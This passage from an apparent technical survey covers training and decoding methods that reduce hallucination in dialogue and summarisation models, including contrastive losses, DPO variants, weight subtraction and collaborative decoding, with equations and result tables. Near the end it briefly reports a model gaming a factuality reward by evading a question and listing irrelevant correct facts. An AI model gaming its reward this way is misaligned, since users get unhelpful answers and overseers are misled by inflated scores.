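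The penalty for contradictions has a different weakness, in that it applies to every word of the bad reply. In one example, a speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years, and the contradictory reply is almost identical but gives fifteen years. Only "fifteen" is wrong, but training also lowers the probability of "working", "real" and "estate", and the log loss on good replies has to raise it again.

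### MixCL: penalising only the wrong words

*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents MixCL, a method that penalises the wrong part of a sentence and rewards the rest. Its task is harder than FaithDial's because the model is given the conversation but no source text, and has to answer from what it learned in training. Hallucination here therefore means false or irrelevant content, whether or not a source supports it.

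For each conversation, a correct piece of knowledge comes from Wizard of Wikipedia's labels. A search system supplies some of the wrong pieces by finding Wikipedia sentences that look relevant but aren't the right ones. The model itself generates others, and an inference program keeps those that don't match the correct knowledge. A mixed sentence is then made by replacing a phrase in the correct sentence with a phrase of the same type from a wrong one. If the correct sentence says that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris, the mixed sentence might place his birth in "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". Some swaps exchange names, dates and places to imitate factual errors, while others exchange grammatical units such as noun phrases to imitate irrelevant content.

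With $\tilde z$ for the mixed sentence, and $\phi_j$ equal to 1 for a token from the correct sentence and 0 for a token from the wrong one, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j}\Bigl[\phi_j \log p(\tilde z_j \mid \tilde z_{<j}, x) + (1-\phi_j)\log\bigl(1-p(\tilde z_j \mid \tilde z_{<j}, x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Training raises the probability of "He was born and raised in" and lowers the probability of the Canadian place name after it. The formula applies log loss and unlikelihood training word by word. Unlike InfoNCE, it doesn't compare one candidate with another, although the method's name suggests it does. Sun and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss on human replies and to a third loss that keeps the model from forgetting what it learned from Wikipedia.

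They also ran the kind of ablation that the FaithDial paper lacks. They measured the word overlap between each reply and the correct knowledge sentence, which the model is not given when it replies. On topics from the training data, the score was 19.1 without the mixed loss, 20.8 when the loss used randomly chosen wrong sentences, and 22.3 when it used the full set of confusing ones. The loss and the choice of negatives each contributed about half of the gain. On new topics, the scores were 16.9, 17.4 and 18.0.

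Three experts rated replies to 100 conversations on familiar topics and 100 on new ones, using Google to check facts. They scored factuality from 0 to 1 and the other measures from 0 to 2.

| Rating | BART, familiar | MixCL, familiar | BART, new | MixCL, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Relevance | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Informativeness | 1.51 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
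| Human-likeness | 1.58 | 1.77 | 1.40 | 1.47 |

Factuality improved with no loss in relevance or informativeness, although with 100 replies per group the improvement on new topics could be due to chance. A version of BART that looks up passages before replying scored 0.89 for factuality on familiar topics, which MixCL matched, and 0.91 on new topics, where MixCL was slightly behind. These evaluations did not test whether the method would keep a model's replies faithful to a text it has been given.

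### DPO as InfoNCE with one negative

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train language models on preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In grounded dialogue, the prompt would contain the source and the conversation. The score of a response is

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

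where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is a frozen copy from before this training, called the reference model, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, often 0.1. A response has a positive score if it has become more likely since training began. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, show how this relates to InfoNCE. Write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two scores, and multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r^+}$:

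$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}=-\log\frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}} .$$

The right-hand side is the InfoNCE loss with a single negative example. The only change is the score, which was the dot product $\mathbf{c}^\top\mathbf{x}$ in FaithDial and is now a scaled log-ratio of probabilities.

This change solves the problem with near misses described earlier, where the loss on averaged vectors did not act directly on the choice between "Sydney" and "Tokyo" as the city where the tour ended. In DPO, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the terms for a shared opening cancel, and the loss acts directly on the choice of city and on whatever follows.

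In a numerical example with $\beta = 0.1$, the faithful response starts with a log-probability of −40 and the hallucinated one with −35. Both scores start at zero because the model and its frozen copy are still identical, so the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If training moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −45, the scores become 0.2 and −1.0, and the loss falls to 0.26.

This score also suits a model that has to write responses. As explained earlier, the best possible InfoNCE score is a ratio of two probabilities. DPO uses such a ratio from the outset, with the model's own probability as the numerator, so learning to recognise good responses and learning to write them become the same task. However, the theory assumes that the bad examples come from the reference model, which is often untrue of pairs made to teach faithfulness.

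### More than two responses

FaithDial's InfoNCE training used up to eight hallucinated responses per conversation, and DPO can use only one at a time. The more general loss of Chen and colleagues, InfoNCA, takes $K$ responses, each with a numerical reward $r_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\,\log p_i .$$

Here $q_i$ is the target share for response $i$, proportional to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$, and $p_i$ is the share the model predicts, proportional to $\exp(r_\theta(x,y_i))$. Each set of shares sums to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the targets favour high rewards. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the response with the highest reward gets the whole target share, and the formula becomes InfoNCE with $K-1$ negatives, which is DPO when there are two responses.

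Larger values of $\alpha$ allow for degrees of hallucination. If a faithful response had a reward of 2, a partly hallucinated one 1 and a fully hallucinated one 0, their target shares at $\alpha=1$ would be 67%, 24% and 9%. A response that reports the tour dates correctly and then asks a friendly question would no longer count as equally bad as one that invents the dates. No one seems to have tried this on FaithDial.

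Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on general instruction-following, using four responses per instruction that GPT-4 had rated. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on two responses per instruction scored 73.8 on one benchmark and 90.7 on another. Training on all four raised the scores to 76.3 and 92.4. DPO on every possible pair of the four responses scored lower than InfoNCA on both benchmarks, so the extra responses helped more when the loss compared them all at once.

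### Rejected answers from the model's memory

Preference training doesn't reduce hallucination unless the preference pairs target it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO often made models less factual. For example, the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The paper attributes this to preferences that reward fluent and confident answers whether or not they are correct. That study concerns truth, but the same could easily happen with faithfulness. Studies that aim at faithfulness therefore build their own pairs, and they differ mainly in how they make the rejected answers.

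In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) use conflicts between a supplied passage and what the model already knows. They write a passage about true facts, then change some of the names. In one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore is an American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The preferred answer follows the passage and ends with Komšić, while the rejected one follows the real-world facts and ends with Charles III.

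The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the altered passage on the simplest of their three test sets.

| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred answers only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

DPO helped a great deal, while ordinary training on the same preferred answers barely helped. That is surprising, since clean data alone greatly improved T5 on FaithDial, and the ordinary training may have been too light. Prompting without any training also achieved part of the gain. A prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to follow it raised Llama 2 to 77.3% and Qwen2 to 58.0%, though it lowered Llama 3 to 32.7%. On the hardest test set, where every fact in a chain is altered, Llama 2 reached 50.7% with the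 prompt and 52.7% with DPO.

Bi and colleagues checked whether a model trained to rely less on its memory becomes less truthful when it has no passage to follow. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by about two points at most. The main experiments did not measure helpfulness, length or copying. However, the share of Llama 2's responses that exactly matched the expected answer, with nothing added, rose from 0.5% to 64.7%, which suggests that the answers got shorter. This may be an improvement for quiz questions, but it could make the model's replies curt in conversation.

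The method also covers only hallucinations in which a model recalls a fact that contradicts the source. Pairs like these may not discourage a model from telling users it loves surfing.

### Rejected answers from noisy generation

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) generates more varied errors without a list of facts. It first fine-tunes a model on half of the training data, then generates a rejected text for each example in the other half. Each token is usually sampled from the fine-tuned model, which is given the source, but with probability $\alpha$ it is sampled from the original model, which is given only the text generated so far. The rejected texts are fluent and mostly on topic, but parts of them reflect the original model's general language patterns instead of the source. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the human reference to the rejected text.

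Duong and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on descriptions of tables, using Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They also adapted CLIFF, the vector-based contrastive method described earlier, to these models. The table gives results for the smaller Llama 2. Faithfulness is the score from AlignScore, an automatic entailment checker, and overlap is measured against the human summary.

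| Dataset | Measure | Fine-tuning only | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | Faithfulness | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| XSum (news) | Overlap | 34.9 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| SAMSum (chats) | Faithfulness | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| SAMSum (chats) | Overlap | 45.2 | 44.7 | 42.2 |
| PubMed (medicine) | Faithfulness | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 |
| PubMed (medicine) | Overlap | 24.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

CLIFF made little difference on any of the three datasets. This result is the most direct evidence available on whether contrastive training on vectors still works at this scale, and it suggests that contrasting the probabilities works much better. The comparison is imperfect because CLIFF was designed for models with a separate encoder, such as BART, and differs from SCOPE in its negatives as well as its loss.

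A small human evaluation confirmed the gain. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions for faithfulness alone. They preferred SCOPE's description in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, and rated the rest as equal.

The drop in overlap on XSum is harder to interpret because XSum's human summaries both add facts and reword heavily, so a model would match them less if it became more faithful or if it copied more. Duong and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation, but their main results include no measure of copying, length or helpfulness, so the second remains possible. Some other methods explicitly aim for copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) builds pairs in which the preferred answer copies more from the supplied text.

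*RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a conversational search assistant that asks the user a question to clarify an ambiguous query. The question should be about something the retrieved passages can answer. The rejected questions come from a mixture of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one given the passages and one given only the query. On one set of queries, DPO combined with log loss raised AlignScore slightly, from 79.1 to 81.7, and overlap with the human questions fell slightly, from 33.1 to 32.4. The study measured similarity to human questions and faithfulness to the passages, but not whether a question helps the user.

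A program that picks the preferred response by counting errors is especially at risk of favouring short answers. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), which works with summaries of patient records, gives candidates credit for each claim up to a limit, so that a trivially short summary doesn't win.

### Preferring the right answer without reading the source

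The DPO formula also allows a model to learn to rank the two responses without using the source. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be cautious and the rejected ones chatty, the model can lower its loss by becoming cautious everywhere, just as the InfoNCE score can reward FaithDial's bot persona.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) tested for this in models that handle both images and text by measuring how much the context adds to a model's preference for the correct response. For existing DPO-style methods, this contribution was close to zero, and models with a smaller contribution hallucinated more. Adding a loss term that directly increases the contribution substantially reduced false descriptions of objects, and the study reports that this also works for text alone.

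This shortcut works less well on the pairs in *Context-DPO*. A model might learn to avoid the famous answer without reading the passage, but it couldn't guess that the passage names Željko Komšić. *SFAD* (2026) combines those pairs with new ones, and creates the new pairs' rejected answers by splitting a text into single claims and altering them in a controlled way.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

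The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the numerical example above, training moved the faithful response from −40 to −38 and the hallucinated one from −35 to −45. Suppose instead that they moved to −50 and −57. The scores would be −1.0 and −2.2, which still differ by 1.2, so the loss would still be 0.26. But the faithful response would be about 22,000 times less likely than before training. The probability removed from these two responses has to go to others, and the DPO loss doesn't control which.

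Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless if the probability moves to responses that mean the same thing, but in their simplest experiments it sometimes moved to responses that mean the opposite. They trained small models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

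The cause is similarity between the two responses. A model stores a vector for each token, and a training step moves its output in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remainder may have little to do with denial, and training raises the probability of any token whose vector points in the remainder's direction.

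For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the CHES score. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and $\mathbf{b}$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{b}-\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 .$$

The score is strongly negative when $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are unrelated and zero when they are identical. It is positive when $\mathbf{b}$ points the same way as $\mathbf{a}$ and is longer, as may happen when the rejected response makes similar points at greater length. High scores identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared words did not.

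This is awkward for training against hallucination, where the most useful negative seemed to be a near miss. *SCOPE* provides direct evidence of the conflict. When the noise level $\alpha$ was low, the rejected texts closely resembled what the model would write. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected texts then fell during training, and the model began to repeat itself. When $\alpha$ was high, the rejected texts were so easy to recognise that the model learned almost nothing. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

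### Remedies

One remedy is to change the loss so that it depends on each score separately. Chen and colleagues propose a loss called NCA, which for a single pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+)-\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(-r^+)+\log\sigma(-r^-)\bigr].$$

At the start of training, when both scores are zero, the NCA loss is 1.39. It falls to 1.15 in the good outcome of the numerical example (scores of 0.2 and −1.0) and rises to 1.52 in the bad outcome (−1.0 and −2.2). The DPO loss is the same for both outcomes, but the NCA loss is higher for the bad one than before training.

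In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the probability of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. The difference mattered most in reasoning, coding and mathematics, where the preferred response is often the one correct answer. The average score of Mixtral, a larger Mistral model, fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. Chen and colleagues recommend DPO for tasks such as summarisation, where a dataset contains better and worse answers but no perfect one. They did not test faithfulness, but grounded dialogue resembles both kinds of task, because there are many good ways to reply but the reply must get facts right, such as the city where a tour ended.

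A second remedy is to keep some log loss on the preferred response, which penalises any fall in its probability. Kebir and colleagues do this for clarifying questions, giving the two losses equal weight. FaithDial similarly combines log loss with InfoNCE. But in the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding log loss worked less well than the third remedy, removing the pairs with high CHES scores before training.

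Removing similar pairs could remove the most informative ones. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, chose pairs with similar wording so that the model would learn from factual differences and not from style. Both summaries in a pair come from the same model, for example as its two most probable outputs. The method keeps a pair only if two automatic measures of faithfulness agree on which summary is better. By automatic measures, it made BART and three larger models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, more factual. Similar pairs worked better than dissimilar ones as long as the labels were accurate enough.

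These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, because similarly worded responses can still have a low CHES score. Two summaries can differ by a single name that the model represents quite differently in each. If so, the best rejected response would have almost the same wording as the preferred one but a different representation in the model. Ye and colleagues worked on summaries, and no comparable test exists for the edited and original responses in FaithDial, which differ in style as well as in facts.

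## Training for rewording and helpfulness alongside faithfulness

Many of the methods above made models copy more as well as hallucinate less. To find out how much of the gain comes from copying alone, researchers have to compare models that copy equally. Some have also tried to improve rewording, detail or relevance together with faithfulness by combining the weights of several models, mixing two predictions of the next word, or adding terms to the training reward.

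### Comparing models that copy equally

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues proposed comparing each new method with a model that copies just as much but has had no special training for faithfulness. They built such models by sorting a dataset's references into four groups by coverage, the share of copied words, and training a separate BART model on each group with ordinary log loss. The resulting models ranged from one that learned to reword, trained on the lowest-coverage group, to one that learned to copy, trained on the highest. Plotting the four models by coverage and faithfulness gives a curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can get from copying alone.

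Three crowd workers judged each of 200 summaries per model, and a model's faithfulness is the percentage of judgements in which workers rated its summaries faithful. The table gives the results for Gigaword headlines. The last column gives the faithfulness at the same coverage, using linear interpolation between the four group models.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
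| Most reworded quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 | |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | |
| All data, log loss | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| All data, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Only tokens that DAE judges factual | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary training, but the result lies slightly below the trade-off curve between faithfulness and abstractiveness. A developer could have done as well by training on references that copy more from the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues conclude that most of the gains from recent methods come from copying.

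The results for truncation support a weaker conclusion, that copying explains roughly a sixth of the gain. Truncation's coverage was 3.4 points higher than that of ordinary training, but the curve rises by only about 0.6 points over that distance. The rest of the gain comes from closing the gap to the curve, since the model trained on all the data was well below it. Perhaps a model learns better from references in one consistent style, which would help the group models and might help truncation too. With 200 articles per model, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

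The selector in the last row is the paper's own method. Each of the four group models generates a headline, a classifier trained on the human judgements identifies the faithful ones, and the selector chooses the most reworded of those. The selected headlines were slightly more faithful than those of the model trained on all the data, and they copied much less from the articles. When human judgements replaced the classifier, faithfulness reached 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6. This means at least one of the four models had generated a faithful headline for almost every article, and the main difficulty was identifying it.

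Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues also tested on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, but their tables give three different versions of the baseline's scores there, so the baseline is hard to place on a curve. The approach also needs references that vary in how much they copy. Those in Wizard of Wikipedia probably vary enough to build a curve for dialogue. Without one, FaithDial's ratings can serve as an informal check. InfoNCE passes it because its replies contained more rewording than those of log loss and no more hallucination.

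### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) use hallucinated responses without a contrastive loss. They train a copy of a dialogue model to hallucinate, then subtract the resulting changes in its weights from the original model's weights.

The simplest form of this idea is task arithmetic. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the dialogue model and $\theta_{AE}$ the weights of the hallucinating copy, which the paper calls an anti-expert. The difference and the new model are

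$$\tau = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau .$$

If training on hallucinations raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new weight is 0.45. The result is a single model of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute.

In *CaPE*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) developed a related method for summaries. They trained a second copy of the model on faithful examples, giving weights $\theta_E$, and added $\lambda(\theta_E-\theta_{AE})$ to the original model's weights. The subtraction cancels changes that both copies share, for instance from training on the same kind of text. The new model's summaries overlapped with the reference summaries about as much as the original model's did.

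Both methods multiply every weight's change by the same $\lambda$, although some weights may have much more to do with hallucination than others. Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) estimates each weight's importance with its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability:

$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)^2 .$$

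Changing one weight by a small amount $\delta$ moves the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 f\delta^2$. A change of 0.1 moves it by 0.5 if $f$ is 100, but by only 0.005 if $f$ is 1.

Daheim and colleagues also train a third copy on reworded responses, to counter the copying that faithfulness tends to bring. With $\tau_1$ for the changes learned from hallucinated responses and $\tau_2$ for those learned from reworded ones, the new weights are

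$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2 f_2\tau_2}{\lambda_0 f_0+\lambda_1 f_1+\lambda_2 f_2},$$

where $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ measure importance on all the dialogue data, the hallucinated responses and the reworded ones.

Without the rewording copy, the formula simplifies to $\theta' = (1-w)\theta_0 - w\tau_1$, where $w=\lambda_1f_1/(\lambda_0f_0+\lambda_1f_1)$. A weight that matters far more to ordinary dialogue than to hallucination has a $w$ near zero and hardly changes. If the weight in the earlier example has a $w$ of 0.1, it falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Subtracting the learned change accounts for 0.01 of that drop, and the factor $1-w$ accounts for the other 0.05. This factor shrinks the weight towards zero even if training on hallucinations did not change it. EWR therefore differs from task arithmetic in this shrinking as well as in its use of importance.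 Daheim and colleagues did not test the shrinking by itself.

### Choosing the examples

For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinating copy trains on responses that FaithDial's annotators labelled as hallucinated. Other datasets have no such labels, so Daheim and colleagues paired each response with the source from another example chosen at random. The response then has little to do with its source, so the copy learns to ignore the source. This worked about as well as using the labels.

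The rewording copy trains on responses with low density and high coverage, which take many of their words from the source but in short pieces. Daheim and colleagues require high coverage because responses made of the source's words are less likely to contain invented information. The filter is imperfect and would probably accept the earlier unfaithful example about a surfer "usually standing upright".

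### Automatic results

Daheim and colleagues applied these methods to Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 780 million parameters, and compared them with control tokens and Quark, a reinforcement learning method that resembles control tokens. After each pass through the data, Quark has the model write new replies, scores them, and labels each with a token for its score. The model then trains on these replies. When the model is used, it always receives the token for the best score. Daheim and colleagues used the same entailment and word-overlap tokens for Quark as for the control-token model, so Quark repeatedly trained the model on its own most source-like replies.

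The table shows results for the smaller model on Wizard of Wikipedia, without the rewording copy. Lower critic scores and higher Q² scores mean more faithful replies, and higher density means more copying.

| Method | Critic | Q² | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.3 | 76.2 | 12.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.4 | 75.9 | 11.1 |
| EWR | 18.1 | 78.0 | 13.5 |
| CaPE | 13.2 | 78.2 | 11.2 |
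| Control tokens | 10.3 | 83.9 | 13.9 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 5.7 | 86.8 | 16.3 |
| Quark | 7.9 | 91.9 | 18.6 |

CaPE did better than EWR on all three measures, and it nearly halved the critic's score while copying less than ordinary training. Task arithmetic also reduced copying. With the larger model, task arithmetic and EWR had almost the same critic score (16.7 and 16.9), but EWR copied more, with a density of 14.9 compared with 12.6 for task arithmetic. Weighting by importance thus seems to increase copying. Its benefit for faithfulness is small when EWR is used alone, but looks clearer when EWR is combined with control tokens.

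As with InfoNCE, the critic may give inflated scores to the methods that subtract a hallucinating copy, because it was trained on many of the same responses. Q² barely changed with task arithmetic and rose by only two points with CaPE. Human raters could have settled the matter, but they rated neither method without control tokens.

On FaithDial, whose references are already clean, EWR had almost nothing left to improve, and the critic's score went from 0.3 to 0.1 while Q² stayed at 66.4. The gain was largest on DSTC11, a dataset of service conversations that draw on several documents, including customer reviews. There the critic's score fell from 76.6 to 41.1, while word overlap with the source rose only from 37.1 to 38.6, so more copying can't easily explain the improvement.

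### The human study

Three graduate students rated 218 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia and DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations with answers in short FAQ entries. They judged whether the source supported each reply, and the table lists the percentage that were supported as "attributable." They scored cooperativeness from 1 to 3, and paraphrasing as 1 for substantial copying or 2 for real rewording. An average paraphrasing score of 1.19 means that 19% of the ratings were 2.

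| Method | Wizard: attributable | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing | DSTC9: attributable | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 1.74 | 1.19 | 89.7 | 2.83 | 1.71 |
| EWR with rewording copy | 75.1 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 94.7 | 2.41 | 1.49 |
| Control tokens | 85.5 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 94.7 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 97.0 | 2.63 | 1.40 |
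| Control tokens and EWR | 96.8 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 98.0 | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| Quark | 93.1 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 86.0 | 2.89 | 1.66 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens with EWR made 96.8% of replies attributable, but raters recorded real rewording in only 8% of their ratings. Average cooperativeness also fell, from 1.74 with ordinary training to 1.50. At that average, at least half of the ratings must have been 1, the score for a reply that does not cooperate with the dialogue at all, compared with at least 26% for ordinary training.

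Only the version with the rewording copy improved on ordinary training in both attribution and paraphrasing. Attribution rose by 2.8 points and the share of reworded replies by 6 points, small gains that the paper doesn't mark as significant. This version was also less cooperative than the model with ordinary training. Teaching a model to reword its source evidently doesn't teach it to answer the user, which is to be expected when the examples are chosen only by how their words overlap with the source.

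On DSTC9, however, the same version's share of reworded replies dropped from 71% to 49%. Daheim and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the examples. DSTC9's references contain long follow-up questions, which lower a response's density even if everything before the question is copied, so a low density there may indicate a question rather than a paraphrase.

Quark is the other exception on DSTC9. Its replies were slightly less attributable to the source than those from ordinary training, reworded it about as much, and were the most cooperative in the study. Overlap with the source is probably a poor guide to quality in this dataset, because the reference replies end in questions that the source doesn't contain.

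Follow-up questions also affect the cooperativeness scores directly, because a reply must both acknowledge the previous turn and ask a follow-up question to score 3. A complete, direct answer without a question gets at most 2. On DSTC9, an average of 2.83 means at least 83% of the ratings were 3. The average fell to 2.50 with control tokens and EWR, perhaps partly because the model dropped routine questions at the end, which a user might not miss. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where many ratings were 1, the loss looks more serious.

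### Mixing predictions with and without the source

Later work on larger models tries to avoid copying while the model writes, with no further training. Yang and colleagues argue that a model writes more naturally when it sees only the conversation and more faithfully when it also sees the source. Their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), makes both predictions for each token and combines them as

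$$p(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid \text{source, conversation})^{\alpha}\; p(y_t \mid \text{conversation})^{1-\alpha} .$$

Context-aware decoding pushes the model away from what it would write without the source, whereas CoDe gives that prediction some weight.

The weight $\alpha$ changes at every token. It rises when the prediction with the source is more confident than the other prediction and when the two disagree. When they are equally confident and fully agree, the paper's settings give $\alpha = 0.75$.

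In one of the paper's examples, the source gives the number of seasons Michael Jordan played as 15, but the model would answer 14 from memory. Suppose that the model gives "15" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.4 with the source, and 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The model is more confident without the source, so $\alpha$ drops to about 0.66. The mixture then gives "14" a probability of about 0.61, even though "15" was more likely with the source.

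CoDe therefore has a second step, which reranks the four most likely tokens. It adds two scores to each token, one for how closely the token resembles one in the source and one for how strong the model's attention is from that token to the source. In the example, "15" ranks above "14" if its two added scores total about 0.31 more.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on FaithDial, giving each model three examples and the correct source. The table compares CoDe with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Faithfulness is the percentage of replies that the study's more lenient judge accepted. The rewording score is 100 times coverage divided by the square root of density, so it falls when copied words are consecutive.

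| Model | Faithfulness, greedy | Faithfulness, CoDe | Rewording, greedy | Rewording, context-aware | Rewording, CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9 | 90.8 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 91.3 | 41.3 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 | 94.0 | 34.2 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.5 | 92.9 | 37.6 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 34.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.9 | 92.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 39.6 |

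CoDe made all six models more faithful, and it copied less than context-aware decoding. Its rewording score was slightly lower than greedy decoding's on four of the models. CoDe thus raises faithfulness without much more copying, which is what Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues ask of a method, but it doesn't make models reword more. Coherence with the conversation stayed the same or rose slightly.

One step of CoDe favors rewording and the other favors faithfulness. Without the reranking, Llama 2's rewording score rose to 33.9, but its faithfulness fell to 85.5%, lower than with greedy decoding. Without the prediction that ignores the source, faithfulness stayed at 90.8% and the rewording score fell to 27.3. The trade-off still exists within CoDe, but its settings balance the two well.

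Five people also compared Llama 2's replies to 200 FaithDial turns. For creativity, they preferred CoDe to greedy decoding 1.25 times as often as the reverse, and to context-aware decoding 5.5 times as often. For naturalness, the ratio against greedy decoding was 1.5. They judged CoDe significantly more faithful than all the other methods.

Larger models may gain less from CoDe. Across the three sizes of Qwen, the improvement in faithfulness shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6 and then 0.7, and Yang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. They also supplied a suitable source for every reply, so their experiments can't show whether CoDe helps a model pick out the part of the source that answers the user.

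### Rewarding relevance as well as accuracy

Reinforcement learning can train for helpfulness more directly. A model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. But the model may learn an easy way to get high rewards without answering the question well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, when asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

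Their reward has separate terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}] .$$

Here $T$ is the number of factual claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that a language model finds supported by web search results. The last term adds $\mu$ if another language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. If $\lambda$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 0.1, a rambling answer with 29 of 30 claims supported earns 0.94 if it loses the comparison. A relevant answer with 20 of 22 claims supported earns 0.87 for accuracy and 0.1 for winning the comparison, so training favours it with a total of 0.97.

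For each question, the model writes four answers, and training favours those whose reward is above the average of the four. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
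| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
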